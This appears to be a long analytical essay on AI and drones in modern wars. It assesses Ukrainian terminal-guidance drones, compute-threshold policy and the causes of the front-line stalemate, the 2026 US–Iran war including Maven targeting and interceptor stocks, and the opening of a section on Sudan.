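Terminal guidance deals with these problems by having the drone steer itself at the end of the flight. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* describes a test by The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, in a field outside Kyiv. The pilot, flying by hand, found an old car moving along a dirt road, locked on to it and let go of the stick. The drone's computer then tracked the car in the camera image and flew to it. In combat the computer takes over for the last 500 metres, which at 100 km/h is about 18 seconds of flight. Since a portable jammer reaches 300 metres at most, the drone has already locked on by the time the signal fails.

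Simple tracking systems follow a patch of pixels and can lose a vehicle that drives into shadow, while better ones recognise the vehicle itself. Neither kind helps if a long-range jammer cuts the link before the pilot has found a target. The widely used VGI-9 partly solves this by holding the drone's height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed zone.

### Why a cheap chip is enough

The software only has to find a few kinds of object in a video image. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) reports that the Ukrainian military does this with models of a few million parameters, about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models. The models run on chips such as the Nvidia Jetson Orin, which is roughly 14 times less powerful than the H200, a data-centre chip. The Fourth Law sells a complete vision module for about $70, and CSIS describes such modules as smaller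 than a bar of soap.

Training is also cheap because developers take free image-recognition software, such as YOLOv8, and retrain it on small sets of combat footage. Ukraine's defence ministry has labelled a large collection of such footage and lets approved companies train models on parts of it.

The cameras are a more serious limit than the chips. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, told The Kyiv Independent that most of Ukraine's footage comes from cheap analogue cameras. The software can tell a tank from a person, but it can't reliably tell a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian, which is one reason a human still picks the target.

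### How much more often guided drones hit

Bondar interviewed Ukrainian officers, drone operators and manufacturers, and concluded that on-board guidance raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. A unit then needs one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These figures are estimates from interviews, not results of a controlled test. A drone counts as hitting its target if it lands within a reasonable radius, so a hit on a tank may not destroy it.

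Other figures are similar, but they also come from interested parties. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, says one brigade's success rate rose from 20% to 80% with his company's products, though he calls the result preliminary. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026) reports that Russia claimed a 77.7% hit rate for its Lancet attack drone. A Ukrainian drone commander who had tested AI guidance told Forbes the results were mixed. Bondar suspects that marketing drives much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones.

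The figures are also hard to reconcile. Suppose pilots launch 100 drones, jammers bring down 50, and 15 hit. Guidance that defeated every jammer and changed nothing else would double the hits to 30. To reach 75, it would also have to prevent most of the misses that come from pilot error, delay and moving targets. A 75% hit rate may be possible for drones that have already locked on in decent weather, but it looks too high as a share of all drones launched.

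The gain is also smaller for good pilots. CSIS reports that highly skilled operators hit 30–50% of the time without guidance, so a 75% hit rate with guidance would be about double theirs, but five times that of a pilot who hits 15% of the time. Soldiers can learn to use guided drones in 30 minutes to a day. Guidance therefore partly substitutes for experienced pilots, which suits an army that is short of people.

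Even a small improvement in the hit rate would be worth the money. If a drone costs $500 and hits 15% of the time, each hit costs about $3,300. Adding a $70 module lowers the cost per hit once the hit rate passes 17%. With the module, each hit costs $1,900 at a 30% hit rate and $760 at 75%.

### AI's share of the damage

Ukraine built about 2 million drones in 2024, including more than 1.5 million FPVs. That year its forces began buying 10,000 drones with AI guidance, though Bondar warned that the real total might be much higher. If all 10,000 flew that year and hit 75% of the time, and the other FPVs hit 15% of the time, about one hit in thirty involved AI guidance, and cheap drones with human pilots made the rest.

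Bondar told Breaking Defense (2025) that she estimated the military wanted at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have AI guidance. If the AI-guided half hit 75% of the time and the other half hit 15%, the average is 45%, so the same number of drones scores three times as many hits as it would with no AI guidance. AI-guided drones would account for five of every six hits. Breaking Defense called the change easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power, which is much more than this calculation supports.

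It is unclear how close Ukraine came to that goal. StrategyPage's *Air Weapons*, a weaker source, puts 2025 production at nearly five million drones of all kinds. The Kyiv Independent calls terminal guidance fairly standard on FPV drones but describes most of it as simple machine vision, like the focus tracking on a good camera.

*Ukraine's Drone War*, a Hudson Institute report by Kasapoğlu, cites estimates that drones of all kinds caused 70–80% of casualties on both sides in 2025. First-person-view (FPV) drones and drone-dropped munitions accounted for about 40% of damaged vehicles in 2024 and reportedly 60–70% by early 2025.

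*High Tech Hype and the Reality of Unmanned Systems* (Mandle, 2026) gives a much lower figure. It reports that FPVs destroy only 10–15% of vehicles, and that most of their strikes come after a mine or an anti-tank missile has already stopped the vehicle. Part of the gap may arise because one figure counts damaged vehicles and the other counts destroyed ones. Credit is also hard to assign. If a mine stops a tank and a drone burns it an hour later, the video shows the drone making the kill, but without the drone, the crew might have towed the tank away and repaired it.

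A count by weapon also can't separate the contribution of drones from that of artillery, because drones find artillery's targets and correct its aim. CSIS describes small drone strikes that wear down the defences around an important target before artillery hits it.

Ukrainian companies made 96% of the drones that Ukraine's forces used in 2024, but nearly all contained Chinese parts or materials. Britain delivered 100,000 drones in 2025, which would be about 2% of Ukraine's own production that year. Ukraine also relies on Western air-defence missiles and on satellite links from foreign companies.

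Ukraine also uses AI to detect incoming drones and cruise missiles. A network of microphones called Zvook listens for them over about 20,000 square kilometres of the country. Each station costs around $500, and a detection reaches the military's shared map within about 12 seconds. The network lets Ukraine leave many radars switched off until they are needed, which makes them harder for Russia to find. When Russia introduces a new type of drone, the developers need about a week to collect enough recordings to retrain the software.

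### The Black Sea

AI contributed almost nothing to Ukraine's clearest local success, which was at sea. By March 2022 Russia had nearly eliminated the Ukrainian navy and could blockade the ports around Odesa. Most of Ukraine's grain exports went through those ports, and grain accounted for 41% of its trade revenue in 2021.

Ukraine responded with small boats that carried a camera, a satellite link and an explosive charge in the bow. The first publicly reported attack damaged at least two ships in Sevastopol on 29 October 2022. Three weeks later Ukraine struck Novorossiysk, 420 nautical miles from Odesa. Kasapoğlu estimates that Ukraine has destroyed or damaged roughly 30% of the naval forces centred on Russia's Black Sea Fleet.

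People steered these boats all the way to the target. Kasapoğlu considers the satellite connection decisive, because it let Ukraine use human judgement immediately instead of waiting years for a fully autonomous boat. A boat can carry a satellite terminal, which costs too much to put on most expendable drones. Short distances also helped. The Black Sea is about 630 nautical miles across, and a fast drone boat can get from Odesa to Sevastopol in under four hours.

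Ukraine's advantage at sea has lasted about four years, longer than any it has had on land. It has let a country with hardly any warships restrict the movement of Russia's surface fleet, though Russian submarines can still launch cruise missiles from the Black Sea.

### How quickly Russia caught up

CSIS reports that either side can copy drone hardware within weeks. Software takes longer to copy, because Ukrainian companies encrypt it and an engineer with a captured drone can't easily extract the model. The VGI-9 also requires a PIN before each mission.

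Ukraine demonstrated drones with machine vision in March 2024, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. Russian developers presented and tested a comparable drone, the Tyuvik, about three months later, in June 2024. They announced serial production in mid-May 2025, about 14 months after Ukraine's demonstration. Ukraine needed much of that time to scale up its own guided drones, so its lead at the front was probably well under 14 months.

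Russia's Lancet drone was already using smuggled Nvidia Jetson chips for targeting when Ukraine was trying to build its own version. But a Lancet costs $30,000 to $35,000, and Ukraine's innovation was to put similar guidance on drones that cost a few hundred dollars.

Ukraine's advantage in mass use of FPVs lasted perhaps 12 to 18 months. Ukraine expanded their use rapidly in 2024, and that August Russia set up Rubicon, an elite unit that combines drone research, training and combat. By spring 2026 Rubicon had about 5,000 people. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian drone innovations are likely achieving effects battlefield air interdiction* describes how, in July 2025, Russian drones were hitting two or three Ukrainian vehicles a day on a highway near Pokrovsk, so soldiers had to bring up supplies on foot. By then Russia was also using FPVs controlled through fibre-optic cables,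 which make them immune to jamming without any AI.

The guidance is harder to counter than to copy, because there is no signal to jam after the drone has locked on. Russian troops have used camouflage and decoys and have fitted cages and improvised armour to their vehicles, all of which change what appears on the drone's camera. Ukrainian developers respond by retraining their models on new footage. It is hard to tell how much each round of countermeasures reduces Ukraine's advantage, because neither side publishes hit rates over time.

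Russia has also gone further in letting software choose targets. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described the V2U, a Russian attack drone that appears to pick its own targets using a Chinese minicomputer and a Jetson Orin. In December 2026 Rob Lee, an analyst at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, said that Russia was using AI-equipped Molniya drones against the city of Zaporizhzhia and AI-equipped Geran drones against Kyiv. The Molniya is a cheap attack drone, and the Geran is Russia's version of the Iranian Shahed. Lee added, according to UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage*, that target recognition still makes many mistakes and that Russia wants to put AI into more of its long-range weapons in 2027. Russia sent more than 8,000 Shahed-type drones and decoys at Ukrainian cities in May 2026, so even modest improvements in their guidance could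 matter.

### What limits on computing power miss

Gupta and Reddie use these small models as evidence against what they call the "LLM mirage", a central idea in American AI policy. This is the belief that an AI system's danger depends mainly on how much compute went into building it, so that restricting compute is enough to prevent misuse. President Biden's executive order on AI, for example, singled out models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Compute appeals to regulators because they can count chips and inspect shipments, while an actor's intentions and methods are much harder to observe.

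By a rough calculation, training a drone's software takes far less computation than that threshold. Suppose a small recognition model needs 30 billion operations to learn from one image, and goes through 100,000 images 100 times. Training it would take 3 × 10¹⁷ operations, about 300 million times less than the threshold, and a single data-centre chip could do it in a day. The Ukrainian developer who wanted to use two million hours of drone video would need about 2 × 10²⁰ operations to go through it once at one frame per second, still about 500,000 times less than the threshold.

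This shows that such thresholds can't stop AI-guided drones. They may still be useful against the dangers the order was mainly about, such as help with biological weapons and large cyberattacks. The criticism applies better to the American chip controls of October 2022, which aimed to slow China's military modernisation.

Gupta and Reddie would rather define weaponisation by what a system can do and what its user intends, and test for dangerous capabilities with benchmarks that evaluators keep up to date. Governments would then know more about such systems, but a benchmark doesn't stop anyone from retraining free software. Lower thresholds would also be hard to enforce. Russia was already under sanctions when it obtained the Jetson chips for the Lancet.

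Large amounts of compute help behind the front. Ukraine's system for analysing drone footage uses so much compute that its operators reserve some of the automated analysis for blurry or high-altitude video and leave clearer footage to people. A side with more compute could run that analysis on all its footage.

### Did drones cause the stalemate?

The pace of the Russian advance is a first test. The European Conservative's *2025 Saw Russia’s Biggest Battlefield Advances Since 2022* gives the figures for 2022 to 2025, and Arab News' *Russian gains in Ukraine restricted in November* gives those for 2026. Both use data from the Institute for the Study of War.

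| Period | Ground Russia gained | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | more than 60,000 km² | about 6,000 km² |
| 2023 and 2024 together | less than 5,600 km² | less than 235 km² |
| 2025 | more than 5,600 km² | about 470 km² |
| Since May 2026 | about 70 km² | 10.5 km² |

The biggest slowdown came between 2022 and 2023, before Ukraine was producing FPVs by the million or had many AI-guided drones. Attackers were already taking heavy losses against trenches, minefields and artillery, which stopped Ukraine's own counteroffensive in 2023. Russia then advanced faster in 2025, although both sides had far more drones than before. So drones did not create the stalemate, and adding more of them did not necessarily slow the attacker.

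Mandle goes further, arguing that small drones are an evolution of older weapons such as the longbow and the guided missile. In Mandle's view, they help in local fights but haven't changed strategic outcomes, countermeasures are making them less effective, and armies still need soldiers to hold ground. Much of this is right, but the article also relays a forecast of peace talks in 2025 and a probable Russian victory with very heavy losses. The talks that year failed to end the war, and by late 2026 Russia was hardly advancing. If drones kept a smaller country from losing the war, they did change a strategic outcome.

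Defence in depth is the main alternative explanation. Kasapoğlu describes Ukrainian positions of two or three soldiers about 50 metres apart, with a company spread over about 3 kilometres from front to back and a battalion over about 7. Attackers have to cross this whole depth under fire. The forward line has 40 to 60 soldiers per kilometre, compared with roughly 2,200 on Germany's Western Front in 1915, though the German figure includes troops further back. Armies had been spreading out for a century before drones, as firearms improved. In the Boer War of 1899–1902, Boer riflemen often held fronts with 400 to 500 men per kilometre.

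But depth and drones are compatible explanations for the stalemate. Ukraine has so few soldiers that it can hold a deep defence only if something else watches the gaps and hits whatever enters them. Drones do this up to about 10 kilometres on either side of the front. An army with plenty of infantry and shells could do it without drones, but Ukraine is short of both. Most plausibly, mines, trenches and artillery created the stalemate, and drones have let Ukraine maintain it with fewer people than it would otherwise need. If so, cheap drones have prolonged the war by preventing a Russian victory. AI guidance can't have contributed much to that before 2025.

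It may have contributed more to the slowdown in 2026, when guided drones were more common, but the timing also fits other explanations. Ukraine was sending thousands of ground robots to carry supplies, and it has been on the offensive in one area of the south-east since January. Russia was also losing soldiers faster. Fakty ICTV's *Скільки території окупувала Росія у листопаді 2026 року* (2026) reports the Ukrainian military's count of 68,104 Russian soldiers killed or severely wounded in November, the highest monthly figure of the war.

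The same article gives Russia's net gain that month as 19.89 square kilometres, or 3,424 casualties per square kilometre. That ratio is less precise than it sounds, because the net gain is within the range of mapping error. It also depends on using net gains. Russia took or consolidated about 197 square kilometres in November and lost most of that amount elsewhere, so dividing by its gross gains gives about 350 casualties per square kilometre. The independent analyst Jomini of the West (2026) reports in a weekly update, *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn*, that Russia lost ground in every week of November.

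### The war and the talks in December 2026

Russia holds about 19% of Ukraine, including Crimea and the parts of the eastern Donbas region that it or its allies controlled before 2022. The Institute for the Study of War judged on 1 November that Russian forces had lost the initiative across the front as a whole, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian forces lose initiative across most front sectors amid record October losses* (2026). Russia has meanwhile stepped up its air attacks on Kyiv and other cities.

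American, Russian and Ukrainian negotiators met in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November, after an eight-month pause that Glavred's *Трамп поспішає укласти мир до січня, Путін вимагає Донбас* attributes to the war with Iran. They agreed on a large prisoner exchange. Officials told the Financial Times that the US government wants a peace deal by early January, before the Democrats take control of Congress, though President Trump denies setting a deadline. Territory is the main obstacle, as Russia demands all of the Donbas, including the part Ukraine still holds.

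In November 2025 the Institute for the Study of War calculated that Russia could take the rest of Donetsk, the Donbas province where Ukraine held the most ground, by August 2027 if it kept up its pace. At its pace since May 2026, Russia would need decades. That gives Ukraine a reason to refuse Russia's terms. But Russia may expect better terms if it waits, because fronts can collapse suddenly and Russia plans to field more AI-equipped weapons next year.

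RBC's *Франция, Эстония, Латвия и Литва призвали Россию к немедленному прекращению огня* (2026) reports that on 6 December France and the Baltic states called for an immediate ceasefire, which the Kremlin has so far rejected in favour of a full settlement. According to Nowakowsky's *Europe outlines framework for Russia peace talks, develops sanctions 'snapback' mechanism* (2026), European governments have proposed separate working groups on territory, ceasefire monitoring, security guarantees for Ukraine and European security. In Sputnik's *Russia Expects Trilateral Russia-US-Ukraine Talks to Resume Before Year-End* (2026), Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said Russia hoped for another round of trilateral talks before the end of the year, but the parties hadn't set a date. If the fighting continues until 24 February 2027, the war will have lasted five years, which is rare for a war between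 states.

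## The 2026 US–Iran war: cheap drones against the strongest military

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began bombing Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran lags the United States in total resources and compute, and is far behind in AI capability, whereas Ukraine and Russia are roughly level in AI. President Trump forecast a war of four to five weeks, according to Al-Sharif's *Trump’s ‘no war, no peace’ strategy on Iran has run its course*. As of December, the war is in its tenth month.

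### From the first strikes to the stalemate

The main bombing campaign lasted 39 days. Foreign Affairs' *Losing the War of the Future* (2026), an essay by Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, reports more than 13,000 American strikes. Iran fired over 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region. Its attacks killed seven US service members and destroyed or damaged at least eight US aircraft. Iran also stopped most shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf.

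Pakistan brokered a ceasefire on 8 April. Peace talks failed a few days later, Iran kept the strait closed, and on 13 April the US Navy began to blockade Iran's ports.

On 17 June, Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a 14-point memorandum, according to NPR's *Read the full text of Trump's preliminary U.S.-Iran agreement* (2026). Axios' *Full text of U.S.-Iran memorandum of understanding* (2026) reproduces the version that a US official read to reporters. In it, the two sides declare the war over. The United States would let Iran sell oil immediately and lift its blockade within 30 days. Iran would use its best efforts to give merchant ships safe passage, free of charge for 60 days only. The two governments left the hardest questions, including what to do with Iran's enriched uranium, to a final deal they hoped to reach in those 60 days. That deal would also end all sanctions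 and include a plan for at least $300 billion of reconstruction.

The agreement lasted three weeks. Iran attacked merchant ships in the strait, and the ceasefire collapsed on 8 July. The United States demanded that Iran publicly promise to stop the attacks and charge no tolls, according to The Straits Times' *US seeks free Strait of Hormuz access from Iran* (2026). On 14 July the US Navy restored the blockade.

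Since then Trump has tried to squeeze Iran's economy instead of returning to heavy bombing. Each government believes time is on its side, according to a Reuters analysis in Khaleej Times, *Insight — Washington, Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens* (2026). Some fighting continues. In November Iran targeted an airbase in Kuwait and sites in Bahrain after US strikes on the Iranian island of Qeshm. On 6 December an Iranian deputy foreign minister said the two sides could restore the ceasefire, end the blockade and reopen the strait within two days, but that Washington had not given a clear answer, according to the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk (2026).

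### What AI did for the United States

American planners used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that puts intelligence from many sources on one map. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains how it works. In 2024 the US command for the Middle East fed it data from 179 sources. Computer-vision models scan satellite images and drone video and draw yellow boxes around possible targets. An analyst checks each label, and the software then compares the distance, fuel and time for each aircraft or missile that could strike the target. The user can order the strike from the same screen. Before Maven, staff moved this information by hand between eight or nine systems.

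This saves a great deal of labour. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people choosing targets for a US Army corps matched the performance of a team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An exercise is easier than a war, but even a much smaller saving would be valuable.

The military added a large language model, Anthropic's Claude, to Maven only in late 2024, so Claude probably contributed little to those exercise results. Analysts can ask the model questions in plain language, and it can look for patterns across thousands of detections and suggest plans. According to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, commanders can also ask for a list of sites such as radar stations or missile batteries, ranked by importance. After a strike, the system uses the damage reports to produce a new list within minutes.

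An anonymous official told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Together that would be a fiftyfold gain, but the number of strikes rose far less. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before Maven. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that after three weeks the pace had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day. The White House total of 13,000 targets in 38 days averages about 340 a day.

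Planners had probably chosen many of the first day's targets in advance. After that, the supply of aircraft, crews, bombs and worthwhile targets probably limited the campaign more than the time it took to pick the next target. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) argues that commentators have exaggerated Claude's role and paid too little attention to how the military organises its work around Maven. Outsiders can't settle the matter, because the Pentagon has declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war.

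On the first day of the war, a US cruise missile hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. The building had once been part of a military base, and American intelligence maps still showed it as one. Klare reports a preliminary military assessment that the school was put on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials told The New York Times that human error was a more likely cause than new technology. Both could be true, because people have less time to notice an outdated map when targets are generated faster.

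The American advantage also depended on a single supplier. Claude was the only language model in Maven when Anthropic refused to drop its limits on using it for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have since agreed to supply models for classified networks.

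### How much AI Iran's weapons contained

Iran's local advantage was that it could hit ships, bases and oil installations near its own coast, cheaply and for months. There is no firm evidence that it needed AI to do this.

Iran's main drone, the Shahed-136, carries 40 to 50 kilograms of explosive and can fly 2,000 to 2,500 kilometres, according to Quwa's *Iran Military News*. It follows a route its crew programs before launch. Onboard motion sensors estimate the distance and direction it has travelled, and satellite navigation corrects the estimate. *Why Iranian drones are hard to stop* (Bekhtaoui, 2026) reports that Shaheds usually get a satellite fix around take-off and then switch off their receivers, so jamming the satellite signal has no effect on them.

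Iranian weapons were more accurate in this war than experts had expected. The National (2026) attributes this to special navigation chips and to antennas that resist jamming. Such an antenna has several elements and combines their signals so that noise from the direction of the jammer cancels out. This technique isn't AI. A Shahed needs only coordinates to hit a fixed target such as a refinery, whereas Ukraine's guided drones need image recognition because they pursue moving vehicles.

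Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026) concludes that nobody has independently confirmed any Iranian use of AI on the battlefield, though Russian help makes such use more likely. Iran's clearest use of AI was in propaganda. Iranian diplomatic accounts that posted AI-generated memes and videos drew nearly a billion views in 50 days, but views don't measure whether the posts changed anyone's mind.

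Iran had also prepared a decentralised defence, in which local units can fight on without orders from the capital. US forces hit more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, but the launches continued. The bombing led Iran to fire fewer ballistic missiles as the campaign went on, but Iran launched drones in their place, according to Army Technology. Outsiders don't know how many drones the bombing destroyed. The Washington Institute counted 19 in the videos that the US military released, which must be a small part of the total.

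### The price of shooting down a drone

Scharre puts the price of a Patriot missile at $4 million and that of a Shahed at $35,000, or $7,000 by some recent estimates. The cost-exchange ratio is therefore about 114, or 571 at the lower Shahed price. The ratio is much lower for cheaper interceptors. Scharre gives prices for two American ones, the Coyote and the Merops, and Arab Center Washington DC's *How Drone Warfare Prolongs Conflicts in South-West Asia and North Africa* gives a price for Ukrainian interceptor drones.

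| Interceptor | Price | Ratio against a $35,000 drone | Ratio against a $7,000 drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot | $4 million | 114 | 571 |
| Coyote | $125,000 | 3.6 | 18 |
| Merops | $15,000 | 0.43 | 2.1 |
| Ukrainian interceptor drone | $1,000–2,000 | 0.03–0.06 | 0.14–0.29 |

The table assumes every interceptor hits. If a Merops hits half the time, stopping a drone costs $30,000, and the ratio against a $35,000 Shahed doubles to 0.86. The Shahed's price is just as important, because it costs more than a Merops at $35,000 but less than half as much at $7,000.

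Even at a cost ratio of 114, Iran could not bankrupt the United States, because the US budget is so much larger. Iran's 4,400 drones would have cost $154 million at the higher price. Shooting down every one with a Patriot would have cost $17.6 billion, about 1.2% of the $1.5 trillion defence budget that Trump has proposed.

The target may also be worth more than the interceptor. Iranian missiles destroyed an E-3, a radar aircraft worth $300 million, and the US fleet is down to 15. If an incoming weapon has even a 2% chance of destroying such an aircraft, stopping it saves $6 million on average, so a $4 million Patriot is worth firing.

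The figure of 114 is also a worst case. The United States and its partners used Patriots heavily against ballistic missiles, which cost far more than Shaheds. The United States also couldn't have fired 4,400 Patriots at drones, because it had only about 2,330.

### Interceptors run out before money

CSIS's *Last Rounds?* estimated that US forces had fired between 1,060 and 1,430 Patriot missiles by the April ceasefire, or 27 to 37 a day, according to a summary in Uncrowned Guard's *CSIS Says Iran War Consumed Over Half of US Patriot and THAAD*. By late July, between 759 and 827 were left, about a third of the pre-war stock, according to CSIS figures in Stars and Stripes (2026). At the pre-ceasefire rate, those would last three to four weeks.

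CSIS has lowered its estimate of US use of THAAD, a system that intercepts ballistic missiles at higher altitudes. Scharre writes that the United States used 50–80% of its THAAD interceptors, which matches CSIS's April estimate of 190 to 290 out of about 360. In July, CSIS estimated that 234 to 278 were left from a pre-war stock of 452, which means the United States had used 38–48%, even though the fighting had resumed by then.

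More money can't solve this shortage quickly. Axios' *Iran war drives multi-year missile defense gap* (2026) reports that the United States received only 172 new Patriot interceptors in fiscal year 2026. At that rate, it would take almost nine years to replace the roughly 1,500 used by July. CSIS expected stocks to recover by 2029, which implies much faster deliveries, but it assumed that the war would not resume. The manufacturer, Lockheed, has received a record $58.6 billion contract, according to bne IntelliNews' *America's missile shield is running low just as Ukraine asks for more* (2026).

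It is less clear how much the shortage has restrained the United States in this war. CSIS's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* judged that the country had enough munitions for any plausible scenario against Iran and that the danger lay in a possible war in the western Pacific. Iran has also used up missiles and may be unable to repeat its March barrages. But Park's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* warns that the United States and its partners may have to take more risks with interceptions. They could, for example, fire one interceptor instead of two or leave a less important target undefended.

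### Scharre's argument that drones and AI are levelling the field

Scharre argues that the United States is losing the technological edge it has relied on since the Cold War. It was once far ahead in stealth aircraft and precision-guided weapons. Cheap drones need no special technology, so the United States can't keep them from its rivals, and it is bad at building anything cheaply. Its army is buying 50,000 drones, about 1% of what Ukraine makes in a year.

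Scharre thinks AI models spread almost as easily, because private companies develop them and foreign companies copy them within months. He argues that the advantage goes to the military that learns to use a new tool first. He cites Stephen Biddle's study of land wars from 1956 to 1992, in which the two sides' military technology was less than three years apart on average. Britain developed the first aircraft carriers but had fallen behind Japan and the United States by the Second World War, partly because it put the air force in charge of naval aviation.

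The war supports what Scharre says about drones. A country under heavy sanctions hit American bases that had once been safely behind the front, and the world's richest military struggled to respond cheaply. But the United States can copy cheap weapons too. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) reports that the United States used the LUCAS, a drone American engineers copied from the Shahed, in its first wave of attacks.

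The war doesn't support Scharre's claim that AI is levelling the field. The United States had AI that Iran couldn't match, and Iran held out with weapons that probably contained little or no AI. A good open-weight language model would not have closed the gap, because Iran would still have lacked the satellites, the 179 data sources and the bombers that make Maven useful. Scharre seems to accept part of this, because he also writes that a country's total compute will determine its AI power. Compute is distributed much less equally than AI models are, so on that view AI should favour the United States.

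### Geography and American politics

Another explanation is that Iran held out because of its location and because of politics in Washington. Iran's coast runs along the northern side of the strait. The United States had overcome its distance from the region with bases in the Gulf states, as Boulding would have advised, but those bases and the host countries' refineries are a short flight from Iran. Ebtesam Al-Ketbi, who runs a think tank in the United Arab Emirates, told Reuters that Iran strikes the Gulf when the United States strikes Iran. The Gulf states say Iran has fired more than 7,000 missiles and drones at them.

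Iran can close the strait without sinking many ships if it frightens shipowners and insurers. Independent trackers counted 106 incidents between the start of the war and late November, fewer than three a week. An Iranian naval commander claims that only five or six ships a day now pass, compared with more than 3,600 a month before the war, according to the Saudi newspaper Okaz (2026), which would be a fall of about 95%. The commander has an interest in giving a low number, and Trump insists that the strait is open.

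Some of the weapons in the strait, such as sea mines, are much older than drones. Iranian state media claimed in late November that more than 30 ships had hit mines that month.

Comparing 2026 with the 1980s gives a rough test of how much drones added, because the geography was the same. The American Conservative's *What Do You Call an Animal That Can’t Escalate, Disengage, or Negotiate?* points out that Iran attacked tankers during the Iran–Iraq war but never stopped enough traffic to change its enemies' policies. In 2026, Iran closed most of the strait within days. Drones and better missiles may explain the difference. But Iran's government was also fighting for its survival in 2026, so it had less reason to worry about angering countries that import oil.

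The political argument is that Iran could wait. Arab Center Washington DC claims that Iran's stock of rockets and drones let it withstand the bombing until rising petrol prices worried the Trump administration. Trump's Republican Party then lost control of Congress in November, which encouraged Iran's leaders to ask for more.

Politics alone doesn't explain the timing very well. If petrol prices forced Trump to make a deal in June, they should also have discouraged him from resuming strikes and the blockade in July, four months before the elections. Since the elections, voters have put less pressure on him, yet he still hasn't returned to heavy bombing. Reuters reports that heavy bombing could lead Iran to attack energy installations in the Gulf, and that Trump doubts it would change the outcome. Iran's missiles and drones, as well as its location, make that threat possible.

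Most plausibly, these causes worked together. If Iran were far from the Gulf, the same drones could have damaged some bases but not the world's oil supply. With its coast but only mines and older missiles, Iran could have harassed ships but would have struggled to keep hitting targets in several countries for months. Geography probably contributed most, followed by cheap precise weapons, while AI contributed little, if anything.

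### A shorter bombing campaign and a longer war

Iran's advantage probably shortened the bombing. The United States stopped after 39 days without achieving its aims, in return for a promise to reopen the strait. Critics quoted in The Maritime Executive's *Amidst Early Criticism, U.S. Signs Strait of Hormuz MOU With Iran* said the June memorandum was on Iran's terms. The text partly supports them, since the United States had to start lifting the blockade, allowing oil sales and releasing frozen funds before nuclear talks began. But the largest concessions, the end of sanctions and the money for reconstruction, depended on a final deal that the two sides never reached.

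The June deal was fragile because both sides could restart the war within days, Iran by attacking ships again and the United States by sending its navy back. This created a commitment problem. If Iran opened the strait and gave up its uranium, it couldn't be sure that the United States wouldn't bomb it again. If the United States lifted the blockade first, Iran could keep the uranium and close the strait whenever it liked. Talks in November were stuck on the order of concessions. Iran wanted the blockade lifted, its funds released and its oil sales restored before it discussed the nuclear programme, while the United States wanted both sides to act at the same time.

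The two governments also disagree about who can hold out longer. The International Monetary Fund expects Iran's economy to shrink by 7.6% this year. The war has cost the US military $48.3 billion, less than 0.2% of annual US GDP, not counting the damage from higher fuel prices. Trump therefore expects Iran to give in. But many officers in Iran's Revolutionary Guards believe they have already won. Alan Eyre, a former American negotiator, told Reuters that Iranian politicians are afraid of looking soft, an obstacle to compromise that Long also described in older rivalries.

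Control over the strait also gives the United States a reason to stay. Tankers now depend on American escorts, and the Gulf states don't want to leave Iran in control of it. If Iran had been unable to threaten shipping, Trump could have declared victory in April and withdrawn.

So Iran's advantage seems to have shortened the war's most intense phase, but prolonged the war as a whole and preserved the rivalry. The war has lasted nine months so far, which is shorter than the average war between states but at least eight times as long as Trump forecast. It may also have made the rivalry more dangerous. European officials told Reuters that much of Iran's highly enriched uranium is probably deep inside a mountain near Natanz, and that Iran now has a strong incentive to pursue a secret nuclear programme. Trump says he will consider his next move in January. Eyre expects Iran to escalate if the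 blockade continues, because its economy can't withstand it indefinitely.

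## Sudan and Nagorno-Karabakh: drones in one long war and one short one

Sudan's army has been fighting the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group it once relied on, since 15 April 2023. In the autumn of 2020, Azerbaijan and Armenia fought for 44 days over Nagorno-Karabakh, a mountainous region of Azerbaijan where most people were Armenian. Sudan's war has lasted about thirty times as long. Foreign-made drones mattered in both wars. They gave the RSF, which had no aircraft, a way to strike from the air, and they helped Azerbaijan, the richer side, break Armenia's mountain defences.

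### The army's early lead in the air

*The Myth of the Gamechanger* (Kurtz, Lacher and Tull, 2025) reports that Sudan's army began the war with tanks, heavy artillery, fighter jets, helicopters and one of Africa's larger arms industries. The RSF had infantry that could move quickly and in large numbers. It captured several airfields but couldn't get any warplanes or helicopters into the air. The RSF therefore lagged in heavy weapons and aircraft, and neither side has significant compute.

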